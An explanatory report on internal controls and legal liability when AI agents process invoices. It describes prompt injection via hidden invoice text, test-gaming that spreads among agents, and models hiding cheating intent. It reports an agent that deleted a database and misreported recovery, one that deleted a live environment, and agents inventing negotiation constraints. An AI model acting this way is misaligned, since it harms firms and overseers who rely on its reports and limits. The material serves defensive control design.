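| Access rights | Each user has one job and one login | Not if the agent uses its creator's login | A separate account with as little access as possible |
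| Segregation of duties | A second person may refuse or notice something | Only weakly, if both steps use one model | Separate permissions and separate sources of evidence |
| Matching | The clerk notices when a normal pattern changes | Partly | Ordinary software for the arithmetic, alerts for changes |
| Review | The reviewer has time to look | Less and less as volume grows | Fewer and riskier cases, with planted errors |
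| Record of who did what | A login identifies someone who can explain herself | No | A log of instructions, model version and actions |

Authorisation limits usually apply to a single payment. That works for a clerk who may approve up to $5,000 and gets through a hundred invoices a day. An AI agent with the same limit could approve 1,000 invoices of $4,900 each in a morning, a total of $4.9 million. The firm therefore needs a daily limit as well, and probably one for each supplier. COSO adds that every AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it. In one of its examples, an AI agent may post an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a threshold that the firm has tested, and several people must approve any change to the threshold.

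Access rights are harder to control when any employee can create an AI agent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. The specialists worried about agents that run with the full access of whoever created them. If a finance director builds an agent that uses the director's login to draft reports, for example, and then shares it with an accounts clerk, the clerk can ask it what everyone earns. The specialists wanted each agent to have only the access its task requires, and almost all of them wanted a register of which agents exist and who owns them. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance services, and their study collected people's concerns without measuring how often these problems occur.

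Segregation of duties traditionally means that different people add a supplier, approve its invoices and release the money. If an AI agent takes over all three steps, whoever edits its instructions controls the whole process. COSO therefore recommends that nobody who can configure an AI system should also approve or review its output. It also warns that AI agents can create conflicts when they assign tasks, for instance by sending a payment for approval to the employee who requested it.

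Outsiders can try to give an AI agent instructions too. A fraudster might add a line of white text to an invoice stating that the finance director has already approved it. A clerk would not see the line, but an AI agent that reads the file might act on it, which is called prompt injection. Splitting the work between agents helps, even if they all use the same model. The firm can deny the agent that reads invoices access to the payment system and let it pass on only an amount, a supplier number and an order number. The hidden sentence then never reaches the agent that pays, although a false amount still could.

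Matching is the control that AI agents weaken least, partly because much of it doesn't need an agent. COSO advises firms to ask first whether simpler software would be more reliable, and ordinary code can compare three quantities. An AI agent is useful for documents in odd formats but weaker at noticing that something has stopped. In one of COSO's cases, an AI system records expected bills from past patterns. When a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the system misses the change and omits that month's expense. A comparison with earlier months reveals the gap, and the accounting team adds an alert for changed patterns.

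### When two checkers share a model

Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10% of forged invoices. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1%. The general rule is:

*Share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses*

Two copies of one AI agent tend to miss the same things. If the first copy misses 10% of forgeries and the second misses 80% of those, 8% still get through, so the second check removes only a fifth of the errors left by the first. Giving the copies different instructions may help somewhat, since a copy that looks for fraud reads an invoice differently from one that looks for a match.

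COSO suggests comparing the answers of independent models, or comparing a model's answers with those of a fixed algorithm. Models from different developers should share fewer errors, but they are trained on much of the same public text, so a firm shouldn't assume that they are independent. It can check by testing two models on the same 200 forged invoices. If each misses 20 and their errors are unrelated, both should miss the same invoice in about two cases. If they shared 15 misses, the second model would add little.

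Giving a checker different evidence is often more useful than giving it a different model. Any model may accept a well-forged letterhead, but a phone call to the number already on file can verify the request without relying on the letterhead.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents that work together can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to find out whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and they were supposed to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

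In the team experiments, the agents could open a shared record of the code that their teammates had submitted. In most of them, a label showed whether an automatic check had accepted each piece of code. These are the results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
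| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The last row matters most for internal control. The reviewer, which used the same model as the workers, approved only one of 172 cheats, so it was an excellent check on individual pieces of work. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

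Vaid offers two explanations, and the results fit both. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. A recorded cheat also shows a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. Even very slight permission can lead agents to cheat. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. An accounts department could easily write something similar, such as "an invoice is finished when its status is *matched*".

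The timing of a warning mattered too. When an honest agent warned its teammates in a chat about the faulty test, 20% still cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Without warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. With warnings from honest agents, it was 12% at the end.

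The results don't transfer directly to invoices. Every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, whereas most invoices can be matched honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The cheating didn't always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, but Vaid notes that in another study, by Hu and co-authors, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

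The risk is greatest for the few invoices that don't match their receipts. Suppose the warehouse counted 36 housings and the invoice lists 40. An AI agent can make the two match by changing the receipt to 40, and other agents that consult past cases can see that this worked. Correcting the entry a week later fixes the books but leaves the example in the files that agents read. The firm could remove such entries from those files and keep them in the audit log, though Vaid has not tested whether this stops other agents from copying the tactic. The firm should also test agents while they can read a shared history, because an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

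### Human approval

The usual answer to all these problems is to have a person approve the result. Software companies have tried this at scale, because programmers commonly review each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

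The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

People were reviewing more pull requests at the end than at the start, which these percentages don't show because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person looked at rose faster, from 11 to about 99.

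The quality of the code did not visibly suffer. Developers often undo a change that causes trouble, and these reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review of routine changes may therefore have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues are more cautious. Reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain, so the evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. The company may also have used AI for the safer changes.

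Reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The review problem came from the volume of changes, and it affected everything in the queue.

Other evidence points the same way, with caveats. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which completed pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review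 rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before the agents arrived, so AI does not fully explain it.

Even a reviewer with enough time may not check properly. Farrag distinguishes automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it) from complacency (paying less attention while monitoring a machine that usually works). A finance manager who has two hours to approve 500 payments has about 14 seconds for each, and after months without an error she may spend even less.

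COSO's guidance gives a test for whether a manager's approval of an AI system's entry counts as a separate check. If she sees only the system's own output before approving the entry, the firm is relying on the AI and needs evidence that it works: the instructions, the model version, a reasoned choice of samples and a record of how exceptions were resolved. If she repeats the match herself for all items or a sample, the firm is relying on her, but her signature alone doesn't show that she did this.

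The firm can also test the reviewer. It might add 20 invoices with known errors to the approval list each month and block them from payment whatever she decides. If she catches 12, the control catches about 60% of errors of that kind. If that isn't enough, showing her 50 risky payments with the order and receipt attached will probably help more than asking her to concentrate on 500. How many payments are worth checking depends on what an error costs the firm.

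### Rules that exist only in a prompt

When an AI agent handles payments, the rule for which ones are risky enough to show the manager often ends up in a prompt, the written instructions that the agent receives. Hydari and Muzaffar define rule debt as the burden that builds up when a firm's decision rules move from its controlled systems into such instructions. Eventually the firm has to find these rules, test them and reconcile them with its official policy. The name comes from technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take a shortcut.

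Consider an instruction that an accounts supervisor wrote in a hurry: "Send payments over $10,000 to a manager, and anything from a supplier that looks new. Pay regular suppliers on time." It seems sensible, but it contains several rules that nobody has approved:

- The firm's written policy requires a manager's approval above $5,000. The supervisor raised the figure during a busy month and forgot to change it back.
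- "Looks new" has no definition. The agent may treat a supplier of ten years as regular even though its bank account changed yesterday.
- The last sentence gives the agent a reason to pay when it is unsure, because asking a manager could make the payment late.

If the firm receives 400 invoices a year between $5,000 and $10,000, it pays all 400 without the approval its own policy requires. The auditors read the policy and may never see the prompt. The rule can also change without anyone editing it, because a new version of the model may apply "looks new" differently.

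Hydari and Muzaffar recommend giving such an instruction an owner, a version history and tests, and comparing it regularly with formal policy. COSO similarly wants firms to treat prompts as controlled settings, with approval for every change and a way to restore the previous version. The simplest rules are better built into the payment system, which can enforce the $5,000 limit and block new bank accounts whatever the prompt contains. The prompt is then needed only for matters that require interpretation.

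Rule debt is not entirely new, since accounts departments have always had rules that existed only in a clerk's memory or an old spreadsheet. Prompts are at least written down, and a firm can search all of them for the word "approve" in seconds. But a mistaken rule in a prompt may affect everyone's invoices, not just those one clerk handles.

### A deleted database and a 13-hour outage

A well-known failure shows what can happen when people rely on an instruction instead of a control. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin found that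 he could restore it.

The agent had permission to alter the live database, so Lemkin's instructions were the only safeguard against it doing so. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything.

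The second failure happened inside Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. A service that shows customers their spending was down for 13 hours in part of China.

Amazon blamed user error. Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader access than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool. The company then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to prefer this explanation, but the remedy is consistent with it, since access rights failed first and nobody else had to approve the deletion. A person with the same access could have done as much damage, though most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system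 to fix a fault in it.

In both cases, the firm responded by limiting what an AI agent can access or by requiring a second person's approval, and neither relied on better-worded instructions. Payments call for even stricter limits because a bank may be unable to recover money that has reached a criminal's account, whereas Lemkin recovered his data from a backup.

### What improves, and what a log can prove

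AI agents also make some controls possible that would be impractical with people. Before putting an agent to work, a firm can have it process 3,000 old invoices and compare the results with what the firm should have paid, which it couldn't ask of a new clerk. It can repeat the test after every change to the model or the prompt. COSO recommends running a new version beside the old one before switching, and sampling the results afterwards.

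An AI agent can also apply a check to every invoice. A clerk who suspects a duplicate may look through the last few months, while software can compare each new bill with every bill the firm has received. Auditors who used to test a sample of 60 payments can have software examine all 50,000 and spend their time on the unusual ones. An error that repeats exactly is also easier to find and correct than a hundred different errors.

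Agents can also leave far better records than clerks, few of whom fully record which documents they opened before approving a bill. Where much is at stake, COSO says a firm should keep the prompts, outputs, model version, settings and tools used. In the survey by Elsayed and Jones, 76% of executives rated a clear audit trail of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical.

The strength of an audit trail as evidence depends on who or what wrote each entry. If the payment system recorded that an AI agent opened an order at 10:02 and released $8,400 at 10:03, that is good evidence that the agent did both, provided it could not edit the record. If the agent itself wrote that it had checked the bank account, the entry proves only that it wrote those words. To confirm the check, the firm has to look for the matching request in the bank's or the payment system's own records.

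The hardest thing to prove is why the agent acted. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and the specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued these traces highly as a way to see the steps behind a decision. But the written reasoning is also model output, and it can leave out what actually influenced the decision, as several studies cited by Vaid found. In one, Baker and co-authors penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention.

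An AI agent asked about a payment it made last month can only make up a plausible account unless it has the original record to consult. A clerk can also give a false explanation, but her manager can question her and her colleagues, and she risks her job if she lies.

Experiments give better evidence than an agent's stated reasons. Vaid tested why agents copied a cheat by changing only its label and counting how many copied it. A firm can do the same with a payment it doesn't understand. Suppose an AI agent paid a suspicious invoice that carried the note "urgent, director informed". The firm could run the case 50 times in a test system with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent pays 45 times with the note and 5 times without it, the note almost certainly affects its decision, whatever reasons the agent gave.

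The test has to be repeated because the agent can act differently on the same input. It therefore shows what tends to influence the agent but cannot establish what happened on that one occasion. The test also works only if the firm has kept everything the agent saw, including the original contents of any files that have since changed, and can still run the same version of the model. If the firm rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone asks about the payment.

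## Who is liable when an AI agent doing internal work causes harm

A firm may have to bear the loss when its AI agent pays a suspicious invoice, even if it cannot find out why the agent did so. Suppose a foundry has delivered 40 pump housings to a manufacturer. The manufacturer owes the foundry the price, and the foundry doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer's AI agent paid a forger instead, the manufacturer will usually have to pay again.

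The outcome can differ if the supplier made the fraud possible. In a 2018 US federal appeals case, one Ford dealer had sold 20 Explorers to another for about $736,000. A hacker got into one of the seller's email accounts and sent false bank details to the buyer, who then paid the hacker. The court held that who bore the loss should depend on which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud, and sent the case back to the lower court to decide that. If an AI agent had made the payment, it would still matter whether anyone had first phoned the seller to check the bank details.

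Other claims require that somebody did something wrong. An AI agent might tell a credit bureau that an honest supplier is a fraudster, or reject job applicants because of their age. When employees do such things, long-established rules make the employer liable, but some of those rules are hard to apply to software.

### How firms answer for employees

The main rule is vicarious liability, or legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else. Suppose an accounts clerk, annoyed about a disputed bill, carelessly tells a credit bureau that the supplier is a fraud. The supplier can sue her for defamation, and it can also sue the firm if she was acting within the scope of her employment, even if the firm chose and supervised her carefully.

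The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines that scope as work the employer assigns and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all. If the clerk made the same call only to get back at a former husband who owns the supplier, the firm would probably not be liable. The firm would normally not be liable either if the caller worked for an outside bookkeeping company, because, as Gabison and Xian note, hiring a contractor does not make a firm vicariously liable.

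Employers are also liable for their own carelessness. Kolt cites the Restatement's rule on negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. A firm that puts a convicted embezzler in charge of payments without checking his record could be liable under this rule. But the harm must be foreseeable, and a firm that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence.

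### Why an AI agent fits the first rule badly

Vicarious liability passes an employee's liability on to the employer. An AI agent has no liability to pass on, because it isn't a legal person and can't be sued. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. If an AI agent defames a supplier, the supplier may therefore have to prove that the firm itself was careless, which it would not have to do if a clerk had defamed it.

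Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. They propose objective standards, under which a court asks what a reasonable person would have done and ignores what anyone was thinking. They apply these standards both to AI agents and to the people and companies that use them. The outcome of a case could depend on whether the court judges the conduct of the AI agent or of the person or company using it.

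Suppose an AI agent accuses a supplier of fraud because it misread a document that a competent clerk would have read correctly. If the court compares the agent with a clerk, the firm is liable, much as it would be for an employee's mistake. If the court instead compares the firm with other firms, a firm that tested the agent thoroughly and checked samples of its work may owe nothing. Only the first comparison leaves the supplier as well protected as it was when clerks did the work.

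Vicarious liability depends partly on control, so an AI agent's autonomy raises another problem. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Gervais and Nay (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that a firm that gives an AI agent a broad task accepts the risk of how the agent carries it out.

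These arguments concern different parts of the law. Control helps to separate employees from contractors, while the breadth of the task determines how much of an employee's conduct the firm is liable for. In internal work, the manufacturer writes the instructions, grants the access and can switch the AI agent off. Courts look at an employer's right to control the work, even if the employer rarely uses it, so leaving the AI agent unsupervised should not help the manufacturer avoid liability.

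The negligence rules are easier to adapt because they concern what the firm did. A firm might be careless if it selects an AI agent without testing it on foreign-currency invoices, or lets it pay new bank accounts without supervision. Gabison and Xian add that an AI agent may choose other AI agents for parts of a task, and they expect courts to treat a bad choice as poor supervision by the firm.

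Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable requirement for AI agents, because their behaviour is unpredictable. This may be less of a problem in practice, since a firm usually needs to foresee only the general kind of harm. Anyone who lets an AI agent pay bills can foresee that it will sometimes pay the wrong one. Kolt also points out that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. If courts applied this standard to software, large developers might avoid building specialised invoice tools and leave them to companies with fewer resources for safety.

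### When the AI agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the manufacturer lets its AI agent settle billing disputes for up to $5,000, and the agent agrees to pay a foundry $12,000. The foundry may be able to enforce the deal through apparent authority, which arises when a principal gives outsiders good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for it. The foundry has a strong case if the agent has been settling disputes with it for a year and nobody mentioned a limit, but a weak one if the finance director had written to it about the limit.

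American statutes on electronic commerce already recognise contracts that software makes without human review. Gervais and Nay argue that an unexpected result is not a complete defence, because human agents surprise their principals too. In one of their experiments, pairs of AI agents negotiated 100 software licences without templates. In each pair, one agent had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, but the AI agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

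A principal is generally liable for false statements that its agent makes within the scope of the agent's authority. Courts tolerate some bluffing about what a buyer can afford, but not a false claim that goods arrived damaged. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The same argument would probably fail for a manufacturer whose AI agent writes to its suppliers.

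A firm can sometimes avoid liability for an employee's act by showing that she was pursuing a purpose of her own. This defence hardly works for an AI agent. If the manufacturer asks an agent to find out why a delivery is late, and the agent logs in to the foundry's system with a password from an old email, it is still doing the manufacturer's business. The case is harder if the agent follows hidden text in a forged invoice, because it is then serving the forger. Liability would probably depend on whether the firm took reasonable precautions against this well-known trick.

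### When an offence requires knowledge or intent

A US firm that pays a company under sanctions can face a civil penalty even if nobody at the firm knew about the sanctions, but it commits a crime only if it acts wilfully. Under a 1909 Supreme Court decision, a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. Suppose a bank writes to a manufacturer that a foundry now belongs to a sanctioned businessman. If a clerk reads the letter and pays the foundry anyway, her knowledge normally counts as the firm's. If only an AI agent has read the letter, no employee has any knowledge of the sanctions that could count as the firm's.

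Courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's knowledge. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that the jury could combine what different employees knew. But this approach still requires employees to know the individual facts.

Gervais and Nay look instead at the people who decided to use the AI agent. A manager is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if she does not foresee exactly how the harm will happen. In another experiment, they had an AI agent set up a server while files went missing and permissions failed. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal and hardly ever simply repeated a failed command. As such evidence accumulates, they argue, firms will find it harder to claim they didn't know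 that AI agents keep pursuing a goal when they meet obstacles.

This argument is stronger for the industry than for a particular manager, who may never have heard of the experiment. To be reckless, she must have been aware of the risk herself. Gervais and Nay also suggest that refusing to test an AI agent in a high-risk setting could amount to wilful blindness, which courts treat as knowledge. But the Supreme Court held in 2011 that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Skipping a test to save money would usually not meet that standard.

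Recklessness is also not enough where a statute requires intent. Suppose the manufacturer tells its AI agent to cut costs, and the agent starts telling foundries that undamaged housings arrived broken and deducting their price. A clerk who did this would be committing fraud. If no person at the firm intended or suspected it, a fraud charge would probably fail, although the foundries could still recover the price. The firm would then repay what it took but avoid punishment, so it would have less reason to prevent another such scheme.

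Ayres and Balkin would close this gap by presuming that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also require reasonable care from the people in charge, even where the law now requires recklessness or intent from a human wrongdoer. They argue that requiring proof of a guilty mind mainly protects people from being frightened out of lawful conduct, a protection software does not need. But the manager who runs the software can still be frightened in this way. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about compensation, but in a criminal case their rule could punish the manager for carelessness when someone who did the same thing without AI would go free.

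O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law. That could reduce the number of cases where agents cause harm, but courts would still need a rule for agents that break the law.

### When the fault lies in the rented model

Suppose a developer's update makes a manufacturer's AI agent misread decimal commas, and the agent underpays dozens of foreign suppliers. The manufacturer still owes them the difference. It may also have paid late fees and hired people to correct its books, and it will want the developer to cover those costs.

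Apart from its contract, the manufacturer has two main routes to compensation from the developer under American law. Gabison and Xian explain that if the software is a product, the developer may be strictly liable for a defect, however careful it was. If the software is a service, the manufacturer usually has to prove negligence. Software has features of both, and they expect AI agents to move closer to services as they become more autonomous. The distinction often matters little for invoices, because American product liability normally does not cover purely financial losses, so the manufacturer would have to rely on its contract.

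To decide which company *should* bear such a loss, Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right. Gabison and Xian discuss the related idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. Suppose the developer can fix the decimal error for $200,000, a tenth of what its 1,000 customers would spend if each paid $2,000 to work around it. The developer can then prevent the harm more cheaply. But if the AI agent makes mistakes because nobody told it how one foundry bills for pallets, the manufacturer can prevent them far more cheaply.

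### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering how far a software supplier is liable for its customers' internal decisions. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 positions at companies that use Workday's screening tools and received no offers. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

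In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact. A disparate impact claim concerns practices that disproportionately screen out a protected group and doesn't require intent, so it doesn't matter that software has no intentions.

Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* notes that the federal discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers.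 Under this theory, the agent is Workday the company, so the court did not have to treat any software as a legal person.

A June 22, 2026 ruling went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Rita Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also held that Workday's liability would rest on its own conduct, regardless of whether its customers were liable.

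Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. The court disagreed, and in July 2026 it refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

Proving the claims may be harder. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Maatman and colleagues report that some of those customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

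On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to block the case from proceeding as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and that the classes proposed for the other claims could include millions. Workday says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

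The rulings matter most for hiring. No comparable statute lets a supplier with an unpaid invoice treat the developer of the manufacturer's software as the buyer.

### California's AB 316 and the EU directive

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute makes no exception for internal use, so it applies to a manufacturer whose AI agent defames a supplier. But it creates no new right to compensation. The supplier still has to prove defamation, and the manufacturer can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

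The new EU Product Liability Directive goes further but covers fewer kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and lets courts order them to disclose evidence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a firm that builds an AI agent solely for its own accounts department is not exempt.

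However, only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for professional purposes do not count. This excludes most of the harm that office work causes. For example, neither a foundry with an unpaid bill nor an applicant who lost only the chance of a job could claim. A worker could claim if they were injured by a casting machine that a defective AI agent, used internally to schedule maintenance, had left in a dangerous state.

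### Contracts and insurance

A developer and a deployer can agree by contract how to divide a loss, but their contract cannot remove an outsider's claim against the deployer. Standard terms leave most of the loss with the deployer. For example, OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also made the customer responsible for checking that the output was accurate enough for its purpose, including by human review where appropriate.

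A manufacturer that spends $15,000 a year on its AI agent could then recover at most $15,000, even if a fault in the model cost it $100,000. A developer has a reason to insist on such a cap, because it charges a few cents per invoice and cannot tell whether the invoice is for $50 or $5 million. Gabison and Xian similarly argue that developers cannot anticipate how customers will use their AI. Customers with more bargaining power may get better terms, but the clerk's manager at a small manufacturer will probably accept the terms as offered.

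Insurance may cover part of the rest. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which would remove cover for almost any claim that arises from the use of AI. But in 2025 the company Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform badly.

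For a forged invoice, the relevant policy is usually crime or cyber insurance. Many such policies have a lower limit for payments made under deception, and some require the firm to have phoned to verify a change of bank details. The wording often refers to a deceived *employee*, so if the forger deceived only an AI agent, the manufacturer may have to argue about whether the loss is covered. It should settle that with the insurer beforehand.

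### Directors and employees

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held since the 1990s that directors have a duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board allegedly had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. In 2023 a lower court held that senior officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

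The standard is hard for shareholders to meet because they must prove bad faith, not just poor oversight. A board that receives regular reports on payment controls would probably not be liable even if an AI agent lost millions. Directors who ignored repeated internal warnings that an AI agent was rejecting older applicants would face a greater risk of liability. Delaware courts are also more willing to find a breach when directors fail to oversee legal compliance than when they fail to oversee ordinary business risks. Shareholders normally bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the applicants.

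Employees are personally liable too. A clerk who defames a supplier is liable even if she was acting for the firm, though the supplier will usually pursue the firm because it has more money. The firm may in theory recover its loss from her. In a 1957 British case, an employer's insurers used this right against a lorry driver who had injured his own father at work. The result was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring most such claims.

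The clerk's liability therefore adds little to what victims receive, but the risk of a lawsuit, a conviction or a ruined career gives her a reason to refuse an improper order. An AI agent faces no comparable risk. Its supervisor is generally liable only for her own conduct, although some financial regulators impose further duties on senior managers. Replacing a clerk with an AI agent removes a deterrent even if the firm's liability stays the same.

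### What liability does to the decision to check

If 1% of invoices are wrong and each check costs $2, finding one error costs $200 on average. A firm that must pay for all $400 of harm from each error therefore saves money by checking. But liability has this effect only if victims can trace the harm and the firm can pay.

A rejected applicant rarely knows whether software ranked her or why, and a supplier may blame a small underpayment on its own bookkeeping. Suppose victims trace 40% of the $400 errors. Without checks, the firm expects to pay $1.60 per invoice, so it saves 40 cents by not spending $2 on a check. A court could correct this by multiplying damages by 2.5, which would bring the expected cost back to $4, but judges rarely know what share of errors goes unnoticed. Better records would help, but a firm that expects to lose lawsuits has little reason to keep them unless a law or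 an insurer requires it.

Limited funds weaken the incentive in a similar way. A $2 check on each invoice is worth the money if it prevents a one-in-a-million error that does $10 million of harm, because the harm averages $10 per invoice. But a firm with only $1 million can lose no more than that, so the error costs it an average of $1 per invoice and it skips the check. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A larger company could create the same problem deliberately by putting its AI agents into a subsidiary with few assets.

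Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to check invoices. An insurer that had to pay the full $10 million would charge a firm at least $10 per invoice if it didn't check them and much less if it did. This works only if insurers can observe the checks and are willing to sell the insurance.

### Strict liability, negligence or legal personhood

Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm its AI agent causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Judges sometimes assess this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Both rules can lead a firm to take precautions, such as checking invoices, but they can also affect whether it uses an AI agent at all.

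Suppose an AI agent costs $0.30 per invoice, and a $2 check of each invoice catches 80% of its errors. The errors that the check misses do $400 of harm each, or an average of $0.80 per invoice. An older program costs $2.60 per invoice and makes almost no mistakes. Under negligence, a firm that checks every invoice owes nothing for the errors it misses, so it pays only $2.30 per invoice with the AI agent and chooses it over the older program. Under strict liability, the firm also pays for the harm, which raises the AI agent's cost to $3.10, so it keeps the older program, which is cheaper for society. Negligence also requires victims to show what reasonable care would have been, and they may need the firm's own test results to do so.

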